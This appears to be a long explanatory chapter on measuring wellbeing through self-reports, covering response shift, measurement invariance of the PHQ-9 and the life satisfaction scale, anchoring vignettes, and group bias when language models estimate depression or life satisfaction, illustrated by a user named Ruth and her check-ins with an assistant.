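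It also assumes that most people shift in the same direction. If half the users become stricter and half more lenient, the average intercept stays where it was. And because the method compares items across a large group, it can't be used on Ruth's single Friday question or detect a shift in Ruth alone. (Researchers use much the same models to compare groups of people at one time.)

Even a clear result needs interpreting. Sébille and colleagues imagine patients whose ratings of their most acute pain fall while their pain in general stays the same. The patients may have got used to acute pain, which would be response shift. Or they may have taken painkillers that only work on acute pain, in which case their answers are accurate and their standards haven't changed.

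### How often researchers find it

Sawatzky, Sajobi and colleagues (2023), in *Response shift results of quantitative research using patient-reported outcome measures*, reviewed 150 studies, nearly all of them on people with a medical condition. Of these, 130 (87%) found response shift. But the studies tested for 4,868 separate effects and found only 793 (16.3%).

Both figures are correct because a study counts as positive if any of its tests is positive. The studies ran an average of 32 tests each, one for each combination of item or health domain and type of shift. If nobody's standards changed, a study that ran 32 independent tests at the usual 5% threshold would still have an 81% chance of at least one false positive. Tests within a study are not independent, and some studies ran far more than others, so the comparison is rough, but it shows why the 87% is nearly useless as a measure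 of how common response shift is.

The 16.3% figure is more informative, but it combines methods whose results differ widely. Shifts were detected in 39.2% of 1,004 then-tests and 7.7% of 3,139 factor-model tests. For reprioritization and reconceptualization, the factor-model rate was just 3.7%. That is below the 5% expected by chance at the usual significance threshold, though such studies often run an overall test first, which reduces false positives.

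In a follow-up, Sawatzky, Verdam and colleagues (2024) tried to explain the variation using 5,597 effects from 171 studies. After adjusting for differences between the studies and for repeated tests on the same people, the average probability of detecting a shift was 20%. It was 30% for then-tests and 14% for factor models and related methods. Method explained more of the variation than anything else they examined, and patients' age, sex, illness and treatment explained no significant part of it. If response shift were mainly a reaction to illness, one would expect the illness to explain more of the variation than the method. Sawatzky and colleagues suggest that the figure for then-tests may be higher because studies using them often run many separate tests without correcting for it. Memory errors would also raise that figure.

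The average size of a shift was 0.30 standard deviations, which is small to moderate. This figure comes mostly from then-tests, because sizes were available for 90% of the effects tested that way and only 3% of those tested with factor models. It also ignores direction, so shifts of +0.3 and −0.3 average to 0.3, and random error alone gives a result above zero. In a then-test study of 50 people with no real shift, the expected size would still be about 0.11.

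The largest average, 0.45, was for intervals of more than a year. Standards plausibly change more over longer periods, but the estimate rests on 14 samples. The 2023 review also counts 90 studies with intervals that long, while the 2024 analysis, which includes every study in the 2023 review and more, counts 25, so the categories in one of them are probably mislabelled.

### Psychiatric treatment

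Response shift is a particular concern in therapy because therapy often aims to change how patients see their symptoms. In *Testing for response shift in treatment evaluation of change in self‐reported psychopathology*, Carlier, van Eeden and colleagues (2019) studied 206 psychiatric outpatients in the Netherlands, most of them with depression or anxiety. Patients answered 37 questions about how often they had various symptoms, before treatment and again about 19 weeks later on average. Their total scores fell from 66.7 to 57.3, an improvement of 0.45 standard deviations.

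A factor model indicated reconceptualization in several questions about mood and reprioritization in questions about physical and cognitive problems, but no recalibration. The symptoms within each area also became more closely related. Carlier and colleagues describe how such shifts might happen. A patient who had never connected poor sleep with depression may learn in treatment that the two are related. Another may give little weight to poor concentration while on sick leave, and more after going back to work.

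The evidence is weak, because the model didn't fit the answers well at either time. On one common index of fit, where 0.95 is acceptable, it scored 0.87 before treatment and 0.92 afterwards. If a model is wrong, a change in patients' symptoms can look like a response shift even when they understand the questions as they did before. Three earlier studies of adult psychiatric patients had also found response shift, especially in questions about depression. In the 2023 review, though, mental health conditions had the lowest detection rate of any sizeable category, at 5.9% of 472 effects.

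If the shifts are real, the scores, which fell from 66.7 to 57.3, are partly answers to different questions. Carlier and colleagues leave open whether the shifts are an unwanted bias or a change the treatment was meant to bring about.

### Do people rescale life satisfaction?

Economists have come to the same problem from another direction. Over several decades in which Americans grew much richer, their average life satisfaction hardly rose, a pattern known as the Easterlin paradox. One explanation is that people adapt, so that each gain in income soon stops making them happier. The other is rescaling, the economists' word for recalibration. People did become more satisfied, but they also came to expect more of "the best possible life", which is how a common version of the question describes a 10. Prati and Senik write the two explanations as different equations, which in words are:

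adaptation: rating = report(satisfaction(circumstances, standard))

rescaling: rating = report(satisfaction(circumstances), standard)

Under adaptation, a higher standard makes people less satisfied with the same life, whereas under rescaling it only makes them give the same satisfaction a lower rating. The man who has adapted to losing the use of his legs differs from the man who has recalibrated in the same way. Both equations can produce identical series of ratings, and Prati and Senik say that no study has yet been able to separate them definitively.

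Prati and Senik therefore assume rescaling and work out what would follow, using what amounts to a then-test on whole countries. In 1959, Americans rated their lives at 6.58 on average. In 1964, another national sample rated their current lives at 6.81 and their lives five years earlier at 5.92. The observed change between the two surveys is +0.23, while the adjusted change, which uses the 1964 sample's ratings for both years, is +0.89. The recalibration is the difference between the two ratings of 1959, or −0.66. Allowing for a memory error of 0.12 reduces the adjusted change to +0.77. They chained such comparisons together up to 2008 and found that American life satisfaction had at least roughly doubled, in line with other measures of progress.

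Rescaling can also hide harm. Average life satisfaction in Ukraine was the same in 2023 as in 2018, despite the Russian invasion. Ukrainians' memories of 2018 imply that it had really fallen by about two points on a ten-point scale. In France, 2020 was one of the happiest years on record by ratings given at the time, but the adjusted series shows a fall. Prati and Senik propose that the best life people could imagine had become worse during the war and the pandemic, so people gave the same score to a worse life.

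Kaiser (2021), in *Using memories to assess the intrapersonal comparability of wellbeing reports*, found a similar pattern in individual lives. Using British data, he estimated that events typically move people's satisfaction and their use of the scale in the same direction, and that unemployment and widowhood affect scale use especially strongly. If he is right, ratings understate how much these events hurt.

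All of this depends on people's memories being roughly right. Prati and Senik assume that the error is the same size over five years as over two weeks. To check, they compared 557 people's memories of their income one and two years earlier and found no difference in the average error. But income is a fact that people can look up, and most have no theory about how satisfied with it they must have been. People may remember 2020 as a bad year because everybody agrees it was. The American series still rises, however, if the memory error is five times their estimate.

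Their strongest-looking validation is also weaker than it seems. In a British sample of 990 people, the adjusted change in life satisfaction correlated at 0.53 to 0.60 with answers to a direct question about feeling better or worse than a year ago, while the ordinary change correlated at 0.34. But people answered the direct question and gave the remembered rating in the same survey, and both rely on the same memory of the year before. Li and colleagues found the same problem, called criterion contamination, when a model estimated depression from a diagnostic interview.

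In German data, new parents' ratings fell by 0.15 points. After adjustment, the effect of having a child became a rise of 0.20 points under one version of the method and about zero under another. Parents may really be happier and have raised their standards, or they may be reluctant to conclude that life was better before.

### Which standard is the right one?

In *Abandoning the language of "response shift"*, Ubel, Peeters and Smith (2010) argue that researchers should drop the term because it lumps together measurement errors, such as recalibration, with real causes of change in quality of life, such as adaptation. Defenders of the term have replied that newer methods can separate the components.

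The objection seems strongest for reprioritization. If Ruth now cares more about her family than her lessons, and her family is well, her life is going better by her own values. Adjusting her ratings to fit her old priorities would hide that improvement. Vanier and colleagues' definition partly answers this objection, because it makes response shift depend on the construct being measured. Ruth's change in priorities causes an error if her ratings are meant to measure how well her lessons are going, but not if they are meant to measure how her life is going by her current priorities.

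Recalibration also raises the question of which standard to trust. The then-test uses the later one. That works for the people who learned to recognise their own dogmatism, and for Ruth, who could only see how tired she had been once she was sleeping properly. The 2 is probably a better judgment than the 4 she honestly gave in September.

Later standards can also be worse. People sometimes lower their expectations because they have given up on something better. Someone who has been lonely for years may rate a week with one phone call as 4 when they would once have rated it a 2, and the earlier rating was arguably right. Similarly, Jakola and colleagues write that it may be comforting that patients lower their standards after a bad surgical outcome, but surgeons should not accept this if safer operations could prevent it. A long series of conversations with an assistant might also move a person's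 standards in either direction. No statistical test can settle which standard is better, since that depends partly on what is good for the person.

### Comparing a user's check-ins across months

Suppose Ruth's Friday ratings averaged 3.4 over the autumn term and 3.8 over the spring term, each 13 weeks long. With a loading of 0.4, that rise of 0.4 corresponds to a rise of one unit in her true level. Random error in the difference between the two averages is typically about 0.3 points.

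A change of standard could distort the comparison just as much. In the earlier example, users' answers had a standard deviation of about 1.1, so an average-sized shift of 0.30 standard deviations would be about a third of a point. If Ruth became more lenient by that much, it would account for most of her apparent improvement. If she became stricter by that much, her weeks really improved by nearly two units. This is what the assistant can and can't conclude:

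| Conclusion | Does it hold? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth's ratings rose between autumn and spring | Yes | It describes only the ratings |
| This week was worse than last week | Usually | Standards seldom change in a week, unless something drastic has happened |
| Ruth now thinks the autumn was bad | Yes, if she has just said so | It is her present opinion, whatever the autumn was like |
| Ruth is doing better than in the autumn | Only with other evidence | A more lenient standard could produce the same rise |
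| Ruth's weeks have improved by one unit | No | The size of the change depends on a standard that may have moved |
| Nothing has changed, because the ratings are level | No | A changed standard can hide an improvement or a decline |

*Does Recalibration Response Shift Alter Perceived Treatment Effects in Patient-Reported Outcomes*, a study of knee surgery with follow-ups after one and two years, concludes that recalibration mainly affects comparisons over long periods. This gives an assistant some reason to trust a sudden drop from 4 to 2 more than a slow drift over a year.

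A company can't solve the problem by averaging over all its users either, because a pandemic or a war may change nearly everybody's standard at once. The company might then report that its users were coping well even if they had only lowered their standards.

The assistant could ask Ruth in March to rate the autumn again. If the original ratings and the re-rating both point to an improvement, as with her +1 and +3, the direction of the change is fairly believable, but its size isn't. If they conflict, as they did in Ukraine, the assistant should treat the question as open. It could also ask about things that can be counted, such as how many nights she woke before five. Counts leave less room for judgment, although the questions in Carlier and colleagues' study also asked how often symptoms occurred, and some of them still seemed to shift.

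Another check uses short descriptions of imaginary people. In September and again in March, Ruth could rate the week of a fictional teacher who sleeps badly, enjoys two of her lessons and argues with a colleague. The description stays the same, so if her rating changes, her standard has probably changed. This avoids relying on her memory of her own life, but it assumes that she judges the fictional teacher by the same standard she applies to herself.

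The assistant could also ask what a 4 means to her now. Most people Prati and Senik asked thought that what they meant by a 0 or a 10 had changed somewhat over time. *Response shifting*, a review of 14 interview-based studies, found that patients explained their changed ratings by comparing themselves with their own earlier health, or with people who were more seriously ill. The researchers in 10 of those studies noted other possible explanations. An answer such as "a 4 used to mean I'd got all my marking done, and now it means nobody was in hospital" would still be worth storing with the number.

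## Measurement invariance: whether the same score means the same in different groups

A score of 4 from Ruth can mean something different in March than it did in September, and something different from a stranger's 4 on the same day. If one group tends to use the scale differently from another, estimates for a whole group will be too high or too low.

A questionnaire has measurement invariance if people with the same true level of what it measures have the same expected score, whatever their group. The groups can differ in language, culture, gender or age, or only in whether they answered on paper or by telephone. Their average scores can still differ if their true levels do, as when one group is more depressed than another.

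### Two people at the same true level

Suppose a distress score follows the measurement equation, with true levels from 0 to 10. The loading is 1 in both groups, but the intercept is 2 in group A and 1 in group B, perhaps because people in group B think it rude to complain. One person from each group has a true level of 5:

- Group A: 2 + 1 × 5 = 7
- Group B: 1 + 1 × 5 = 6

A service that offers help to anyone scoring above 6.5 will offer it only to the first person. That threshold corresponds to a true level of 4.5 in group A and 5.5 in group B.

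Changes are still comparable. If both people improve from a true level of 5 to 3, both scores fall by two points. But if group B's loading is halved to 0.5, the second person's expected score falls only from 3.5 to 2.5, and a company comparing the groups would conclude that its app had helped group B half as much. The cut-off also stops working for group B, because even someone with the worst possible distress has an expected score of only 6.

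Researchers usually distinguish three levels of invariance, each of which includes the ones above it:

| Level | What is the same in each group | What one can compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | The structure: which items measure which construct | People within one group, but not numbers between groups |
| Metric | The loadings | Changes, and how strongly the construct is related to something else, such as income |
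| Scalar | The intercepts | Group averages |

The scale in the example has metric but not scalar invariance at first, and it has neither once the loadings differ. Some researchers add a fourth level, strict invariance, which also requires the random errors to be equally large in each group. Without it, a single cut-off will misclassify more people in the group with the noisier answers, even if the groups' averages can be compared.

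Researchers test the levels with the same factor models that detect response shift, but compare groups instead of two points in time. They constrain the loadings to be equal across groups, then the intercepts as well, and check how much worse the model fits at each step. With tens of thousands of people, an ordinary significance test rejects equality even when the differences are trivial, so researchers rely more on fit indices. Many conclude that invariance fails at a step if the comparative fit index (CFI), where 1 is a perfect fit, drops by more than 0.01.

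The test checks whether any item stands out from the rest so, as with response shift, it can't detect a bias that affects every item equally. If people in group B understate every symptom by the same amount, the model treats the whole gap in scores as a real difference in distress.

### Findings for the PHQ-9

In Amsterdam, 26.4% of women of Turkish origin scored 10 or more on the PHQ-9, compared with 8.5% of women of Dutch origin. Galenkamp, Stronks and colleagues (2017), in *Measurement invariance testing of the PHQ-9 in a multi-ethnic population in Europe*, tested whether the questionnaire itself could be producing such gaps. They compared 23,182 adults of Dutch, South-Asian Surinamese, African Surinamese, Ghanaian, Turkish and Moroccan origin. All four levels of invariance held for both men and women, and the comparative fit index (CFI) fell by no more than 0.006 at any step. Neither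 the language of the questionnaire nor whether people answered online, on paper or with an interviewer made a difference.

Galenkamp and colleagues conclude that the gaps reflect real differences in symptoms. They are probably right, although the blind spot applies here too. An earlier Dutch study that used diagnostic interviews found a similar order, with depressive disorders in 15% of adults of Turkish origin, 7% of those of Moroccan origin and 4% of those of Dutch origin. But another study found that five items of that interview worked differently for Turkish and Dutch respondents, so the interview isn't an unbiased check. Only 28% of the people invited to the Amsterdam study took part, and the rest may have included those most likely to read the questions differently.

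What looks like a cultural difference may come from a clumsily worded item. The eighth PHQ-9 item asks about both moving or speaking slowly and the opposite, being restless. In an earlier study of about 300 patients, this item worked differently for Surinamese and Dutch men. Galenkamp and colleagues found in a pre-test that people struggled with the item, so they split it into two questions. They suspect that this is why the difference didn't appear in their data.

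Other large studies have found PHQ-9 scores comparable between groups, mostly within one country. *Valid group comparisons can be made with the Patient Health Questionnaire (PHQ-9)* reports invariance for almost all comparisons by sex, age, education, wealth, marital status and area among 30,449 people in Peru. *Adaptation to San Martín Quechua and psychometric analysis* cites a study of 90,846 people in Brazil that found invariance by age and sex.

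Comparisons between countries are fewer and less clear. Caldichoury, Morales-Asencio and colleagues (2025), in *Factorial invariance of the Spanish version of the PHQ-9*, report strict invariance across 15 Latin American countries, with 12,124 participants. However, their test by sex has 24 degrees of freedom per group, and the 144 they report for the country test would then fit six groups, not 15, so it is unclear which countries they compared. In *Are comparisons of mental disorders between Chinese and German students possible?*, neither the loadings nor the intercepts were fully equal. Lack of interest was more closely tied to depression among the Chinese students, while trouble sleeping was more closely tied to it among the German students.

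An item can also work differently across groups even when the total score is comparable. Shaff, Kahn and Wilcox (2024), in *An examination of the psychometric properties of the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 (PHQ-9)*, studied 1,012 multiracial Americans and found no difference in measurement between those with and without White ancestry. But the item on thoughts of death or self-harm worked differently across generations, with younger people more likely to report such thoughts. This matters for any service that responds to that item separately.

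How a questionnaire is given can also affect what its scores mean. *Longitudinal measurement invariance of the patient health questionnaire in a German sample* found that loadings on the PHQ-8 differed between the first assessment and the later ones, but not among the later ones. This is most likely because the researchers had switched between a self-completed form and a telephone interview. The Amsterdam study found no such effect, but a company that moves a questionnaire from a form into a chat with an assistant should still test whether the scores remain comparable.

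### Life satisfaction in 65 nations

The Satisfaction With Life Scale has five statements, such as "I am satisfied with my life", which people rate from strong disagreement to strong agreement. In *Life satisfaction around the world*, Swami, Stieger and colleagues (2025) analysed answers from 56,968 people in 65 nations and 40 languages. Because several nations used more than one language, there were 72 national groups.

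| Groups compared | Drop in CFI with equal loadings | Further drop with equal intercepts |
|---|---|---|
| 72 national groups | 0.022 | 0.108 |
| 40 languages | 0.015 | 0.087 |
| Gender identities | 0.002 | 0.003 |
| Age groups | 0.001 | 0.008 |

Swami and colleagues allowed a drop of about 0.02 for loadings and 0.01 for intercepts. By that standard, the scale is fully comparable between women and men and between younger and older adults. Across nations and languages, the loadings are similar enough to meet it, but the intercepts are far from equal. All five items had the same loadings and intercepts in only seven of the 72 groups.

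The statement "The conditions of my life are excellent" was the most problematic. Swami and colleagues suggest that "excellent" may have different connotations in different languages, or that some people don't think a satisfying life needs excellent conditions. They also cite interviews about life satisfaction in which Germans talked more about basic needs such as housing, while Chinese participants talked about good living conditions such as a high income.

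Intercepts differed even between languages within a country, in all six countries where the researchers could check. Translation may explain this, but people who answer in English in the Philippines may also differ in many other ways from those who answer in Tagalog. Through an oversight, some versions had five response options and others seven, including the English and French versions in Canada, which had five and seven respectively. Swami and colleagues converted the scores to a common scale and found no sign that the number of options mattered overall, but the mismatch makes the Canadian comparison harder to interpret.

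The scale's scores are more comparable between groups within one country. *Do Cross-Group Differences in Life Satisfaction Reflect Measurement Bias or True Differences* (Joshanloo, 2022) found equal loadings and intercepts across gender, age, education and national background among 5,369 people in the Netherlands. Together with the PHQ-9 studies, this suggests that a company can compare older and younger users in one country with some confidence, but should be more cautious about ranking users in Japan against users in Brazil.

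### Does a failed test matter?

Many failures of invariance are too small to matter in practice. Suppose that, at the same level of depression, one group answers a single PHQ-9 item 0.2 points higher than another. Its total is then 0.2 points too high on a scale from 0 to 27, which affects only people right beside the cut-off. If all nine items are 0.2 points too high, the total is 1.8 points too high, which is more serious, but an invariance test can't detect that pattern. Knowing how many points the difference adds to the score, and for whom, is therefore more useful than knowing whether the test was passed.

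Partial invariance can also be enough to compare group averages. Researchers use a few items as anchors, keeping their loadings and intercepts equal across groups, and let the other items differ. Swami and colleagues anchored their comparison of nations on "In most ways my life is close to my ideal" and "I am satisfied with my life". They also excluded the samples from Iraq and Nigeria and the Arabic-speaking sample from the United Arab Emirates. The resulting model fitted reasonably well, so they think researchers can compare national averages with some caution.

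The result depends on choosing the right anchors. If two items are 0.3 points higher in one country than the other three items would predict, we can't tell from the data alone whether people there overrate those two or underrate the other three. The correction also exists only inside the fitted model, so an app that adds up the raw answers and compares the total with 10 doesn't benefit from it.

### Anchoring vignettes

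Researchers need evidence from outside the questionnaire to detect a habit that affects every item. One source is anchoring vignettes, which are descriptions of imaginary people, like the teacher whose week Ruth could rate. If two groups rate the same vignette differently, the difference should reflect how they use the scale.

In the earlier example with loadings of 1, group A would rate a vignette at a true level of 4 as a 6, and group B would rate it as a 5. Adding the one-point difference to group B's scores correctly gives both people at level 5 a score of 7. The researcher only needs to know that the vignette is at the same level for both groups, not that this level is 4.

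If the loadings may differ too, researchers need a second vignette. Suppose the two vignettes have true levels of 3 and 7. Group A rates them 5 and 9, while group B, with its loading of 0.5, rates them 2.5 and 4.5. Group A's ratings are four points apart and group B's are two, so group B's loading is half of group A's.

The method rests on two assumptions:

- Response consistency: people judge the imaginary person by the standard they apply to themselves. This fails if Ruth is strict with herself and generous to strangers.
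- Vignette equivalence: everyone understands the description as the same level. "She argued with her head teacher" may describe an ordinary Tuesday in one country and a disaster in another.

Translation can make the second assumption false, just as it can change what a questionnaire item means. Vignettes also take time to read, and a user in a hurry will rate them carelessly.

Researchers can instead estimate how a person uses the scale from their answers to many unrelated questions. They subtract the person's average answer and divide by the spread of their answers, which removes a habit of agreeing with everything or picking extremes. This assumes that people don't really differ in their average position on those questions. If Ruth is content with her job, her flat, her friends and her health, the correction will remove her contentment as if it were a habit.

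### Biased questionnaires and unequal accuracy

In *A Conceptual Framework for Investigating and Mitigating Machine Learning Measurement Bias (MLMB)*, Tay, Woo and colleagues describe two ways a model that estimates questionnaire scores from language can be unfair to a group. It can give members of one group higher estimates than equally depressed members of another, or it can be less accurate for one group. They also warn that the "ground truth" (the data a model learns to predict) may not be equivalent between groups. For models of depression, these data are often questionnaire scores.

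An audit that compares a model's accuracy in each group can detect unequal accuracy, but it can't detect a biased questionnaire. Take the two people at a true level of 5 again, whose questionnaire scores are 7 and 6, and two possible models:

| Model | Estimate, group A | Estimate, group B | Error against the questionnaire, A and B | Equal estimates for equal distress? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the questionnaire | 7 | 6 | 0 and 0 | No |
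| Corrects for the groups' scale use | 7 | 7 | 0 and 1 | Yes |

The first model is perfectly accurate for both groups when measured against the questionnaire, but it reproduces the questionnaire's bias in full. The second model treats the two people alike, but it would appear less accurate for group B in the audit. A company that kept adjusting its model until the audit results looked good would be training the model to reproduce the bias.

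In *DepressLLM* (2025), psychiatrists reviewed cases where a model's estimate of depression disagreed with the PHQ-9, and in some they thought the questionnaire was wrong. They suspected that one participant had under-reported symptoms out of resignation, as in the remark "Isn't everyone like this?" For another, they thought a low score might reflect distress that showed up as physical complaints. If such habits are more common in one group than another, the questionnaire will understate depression more in that group. Researchers have often claimed that non-Western populations tend to express low mood through physical complaints, but Galenkamp and colleagues cite studies that found this tendency everywhere.

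### Depression and race in Facebook posts

The best-known example of unequal accuracy comes from Rai, Stade and colleagues (2024), in *Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race*. They recruited 868 American Facebook users, half of them Black and half White, matched on age and gender. Everyone filled in the PHQ-9 and shared their status updates. The researchers then trained models to predict the scores from the language of one group and tested them on each group:

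| Training data | Correlation with PHQ-9, White users | Correlation with PHQ-9, Black users |
|---|---|---|
| White users' posts | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| Black users' posts | 0.20 | 0.13 |

A correlation of 0.39 accounts for about 15% of the variance in scores, and one of 0.13 for less than 2%. A lack of Black users' writing in the training data doesn't seem to explain the weaker correlation, because training on their writing didn't help. A larger sample might have helped, since each model was trained on only a few hundred people.

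Word use gives a better clue. White users with higher PHQ-9 scores wrote "I", "me" and "my" more often. Black users used these words more overall, but those with higher scores didn't use them more often than those with lower scores. Five of the 23 negative topics the researchers examined, including worthlessness and despair, showed the same pattern. In the measurement equation, these signals have a clear loading for white users and a loading near zero for Black users, which is a failure of metric invariance. Rai and colleagues suggest that depression may not show in the language of Black users, or may show in features they didn't examine, such as tone of voice.

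Most of the gap probably comes from a difference between groups in how language relates to depression, rather than from the PHQ-9. If the PHQ-9 were noisier among Black participants, any model's predictions would correlate less with it. But for noise alone to lower the correlation from 0.39 to 0.13, the PHQ-9's reliability would have to fall from about 0.89 to about 0.10, and nothing in the invariance studies suggests so large a drop.

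Unequal accuracy also distorts estimates for people who are very unwell. As with the Ash model, weaker evidence pulls predictions closer to the average. If predictions were scaled to fit each group, White users who scored 10 points above their group's average would get predictions 1.5 points above that average, while Black users who did so would get predictions only 0.2 points above theirs.

These models used word counts, topics and BERT, an early language model, so the figures don't carry over to current assistants. *Assessing Algorithmic Bias in Language-Based Depression Detection* (Junias, Kini and Chaspari, 2025) tested GPT-4o-mini on transcripts of clinical interviews. GPT-4o-mini did better than an older kind of model, especially for Hispanic participants, but differences between racial groups remained, and a prompt telling it to treat everyone equally didn't reliably reduce them. But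 the sample included only three Hispanic people with depression, so missing one changes that group's detection rate by 33 percentage points.

*When Symptoms Are Not Enough* (Zhu, Korhummel and colleagues, 2026) is more recent, has a larger sample and doesn't depend on a questionnaire. It tested five models on interviews in which 555 people talked about recent stressful experiences, and compared the models' answers with diagnoses from separate clinical interviews. For depression, all five models were more accurate for White participants, by 3 to 8 percentage points. GPT-5 Mini, for example, was 84% accurate for White participants and 81% for the others. With only about 120 non-White participants, chance would typically produce a difference of around 4 points. For anxiety, GPT-5 Mini's gap was larger (69% against 56%), while GPT-4.1 Mini had none.

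Accuracy is a poor measure for this purpose. Only 14.6% of the participants were depressed, so a program that always answered "no" would have been right 85% of the time. It would also have looked fair between any two groups with the same rate of depression, while missing every case in both. This problem makes it hard to interpret the finding that all five models judged depression more accurately in men. If a smaller share of the men were depressed, a model that tends to answer "no" would be more accurate for them even if it were no better at detecting depression in men.

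Zhu and colleagues also looked at GPT-4.1 Mini's explanations for its answers. When it missed anxiety or post-traumatic stress, the explanation often listed symptoms but also mentioned coping, social support or normal functioning. If the explanations reflect how the model reaches its answers, people from cultures that expect them to emphasize how well they are coping would get lower estimates at the same level of distress, but the study didn't test this.

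### Predicting life satisfaction in 64 countries

*Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models can estimate people's life satisfaction. The researchers turned World Values Survey answers from 1,000 people in each of 64 countries into short profiles, which included each person's country and details such as income, health, education and perceived freedom. Four models then predicted each person's life satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 10. The models had only these profiles and no conversation, so the study tests their assumptions about people rather than their ability to interpret what someone says.

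The predictions were off by an average of 1.57 points for GPT-4o mini and LLaMA 3.3 70B and 1.80 for Gemma 3 27B, with Claude 3.5 Haiku also in this range. An ordinary regression was off by 1.37, but it had the advantage of being fitted to 80% of the survey, while the language models got no examples. All the methods did worst on people dissatisfied with their lives.

The models also understated the differences between countries. After adjustment for income, health and other personal circumstances, average satisfaction ranged from 2.1 points below the American level to 1.0 above it. The models predicted that most countries would be within half a point of the American level. People in Mexico, Colombia and Peru were more satisfied than the models predicted, and people in Ethiopia, Iraq and Zimbabwe were less satisfied.

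Pataranutaporn and colleagues attribute much of this to training data dominated by rich, English-speaking countries. Some of their evidence fits that explanation well. In the survey, income mattered more for satisfaction in poorer countries, while the models' predictions gave it nearly the same effect everywhere. Errors were also larger in countries with less internet use, although noisier survey answers there would produce the same pattern.

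However, they count every departure from the survey as a model error, and the survey measures life satisfaction with a single question, which can't be tested for invariance. Swami and colleagues' results make it likely that intercepts for such questions differ between countries. If Mexicans give higher ratings than Ethiopians partly because they use the scale differently, a model that narrows the gap is partly removing a bias, but if the whole gap is real, the model is erasing a difference in how people's lives are going. Vignettes could help show how much of the gap comes from scale use. The four models are now old, but testing newer ones against the same question would not solve this problem.

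### Adjusting for a user's group

If groups use a scale differently, an assistant could correct for the user's group. Pataranutaporn and colleagues tried a simple version of this by telling Claude 3.5 Haiku that average life satisfaction is typically lower in Sub-Saharan countries than in most other regions. Its predictions for people in Ethiopia, Kenya, Nigeria and Zimbabwe fell and came closer to the survey results. But its predictions for other regions, including Latin America, also changed, and the model may have started to weigh personal circumstances such as income and health differently.

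A more basic objection is that the statement about Sub-Saharan countries changes what the assistant expects of a person before it considers anything the person has said, whereas a correction for scale use changes how it interprets an answer. Group-based expectations can make estimates more accurate on average, but they are also what people mean by stereotyping.

A group average influences an estimate more when the system has less information about the person. After Ruth's first check-in, the best estimate of her level was 6.5, halfway between the 7.5 her answer indicated and the average user's 5.5. If the assistant used the average for teachers, 4.5, instead, its estimate would fall to 6.0, although her answer was the same. With five comparable questions and a reliability of 0.83, the choice of average would shift her estimate by only 0.17.

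Correcting only for scale use is easier to defend, but it may do little to correct an individual's score. Suppose two equally large groups differ by 0.2 points on average in how generously they rate, and the standard deviation within each group is 0.5. The group correction removes only about 4% of the variance in people's rating habits. The assistant would also have to ask for or guess the user's ethnicity or nationality, and a wrong guess would add an error. Asking Ruth to rate two imaginary weeks would give it direct evidence of how she uses the scale, without assuming anything about teachers.

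## Judging feelings from conversation instead of asking

Vignettes, re-ratings and extra items all correct a self-report by asking the person for more self-reports. An assistant could instead work from what Ruth has already written. One Friday she taps 4 on the check-in, and at eleven that night she types "just do the worksheet, I can't look at another fraction". She wasn't answering a question about her mood, so she had no scale to misuse and little reason to pretend she felt fine. But the assistant has to interpret the message, because she could be exhausted, joking, or busy with something else.

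### Who knows best how a person feels?

Philosophers call the special standing people have on their own mental states "first-person authority". If Ruth sincerely says she isn't sad, anyone who disagrees needs a good reason, because she can notice the feeling itself while others have to infer it from what she says and does. She also knows her circumstances better, such as whether she was watching a film at the time.

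A user's authority on her own wellbeing is strongest for momentary feelings. It is also strong for her overall judgement of her life, since that is a matter of her opinion. It is weaker for symptoms. People can be irritable for weeks and blame their colleagues, or realise only after treatment how ill they were. The eighth item of the PHQ-9 includes moving or speaking so slowly that other people could have noticed, and those people may know better than she does whether this happened.

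In 2010, the psychologist Simine Vazire tested which personality traits people judge best in themselves and which are judged better by others. She collected ratings of 165 people from themselves, their friends and strangers, and compared these with how the people behaved in laboratory tests. People were the best judges of their own traits related to anxiety, which are hard to see from outside. Friends were the best judges of traits related to intellect, probably because people have a motive to flatter themselves about those. For visible traits such as talkativeness, everyone did about equally well. The study measured lasting traits rather than moods, but the results suggest that an observer has most to add when a feeling shows in behaviour or the person would rather not admit it.

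Vazire needed a third measure, the laboratory tests, to find cases where friends judged a person more accurately than the person did. Most studies of AI models use self-report as the only criterion, so they can't show when a model's judgment is more accurate than the person's own.

### Authors' labels and readers' guesses

In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked 123 American social media users to submit a total of 729 of their own posts and tick every emotion they had expressed in each, from a list of 27 plus "neutral". Six other people then labelled each post, including three who shared the poster's age group, gender and race and three who differed on at least two of these. Five language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, also labelled the posts.

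The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement two raters would reach by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose an author and a reader each mark 10 of 100 posts as sad, and 4 of these are the same posts. They agree on those 4 and on the 84 that neither marked, so their observed agreement is 88%. But two people who each marked 10 posts at random would agree on 82% of them on average, nearly all by leaving the same posts unmarked. Kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement above chance (88 - 82 = 6 points) by the most possible above chance (100 - 82 = 18 points), which gives 0.33. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

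For individual emotions, kappa between authors and readers ran from 0 to 0.45. The models did better than the human readers on most emotions:

| Readers (majority vote) | Share of the authors' emotions they found | Share of their own labels that matched the author's | Median kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| People similar to the author | 29% | 38% | 0.28 |
| People different from the author | 24% | 36% | 0.24 |
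| Language models | 50% | 38% | 0.32 |

The models' advantage came from finding more of the emotions the authors had ticked. When the models named an emotion, they were right no more often than people similar to the author. They also judged only 0.1% of posts to be neutral, compared with 6.3% for the authors. An assistant that did the same would hardly ever conclude that Ruth was feeling nothing in particular. For sadness and grief, which matter most for wellbeing, people similar to the author did as well as the models or better. Telling the models the author's age, gender and race barely helped.

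These models are now old, and newer ones may read the same posts better. But some of the disagreement has nothing to do with the reader's skill. One author introduced a pet dove in a short, cheerful post and labelled it with love, excitement and optimism, and a reader could hardly have inferred all three from the text. The authors' labels are also an imperfect standard. Li and colleagues asked which emotions people had expressed, which may differ from what they felt, and some posts were up to a year old. The researchers thought that 9.2% of the labels couldn't reasonably be justified by the post, but kept them because nobody else can check what an author felt. An author who labelled the same post twice would probably also choose slightly different labels the second time.

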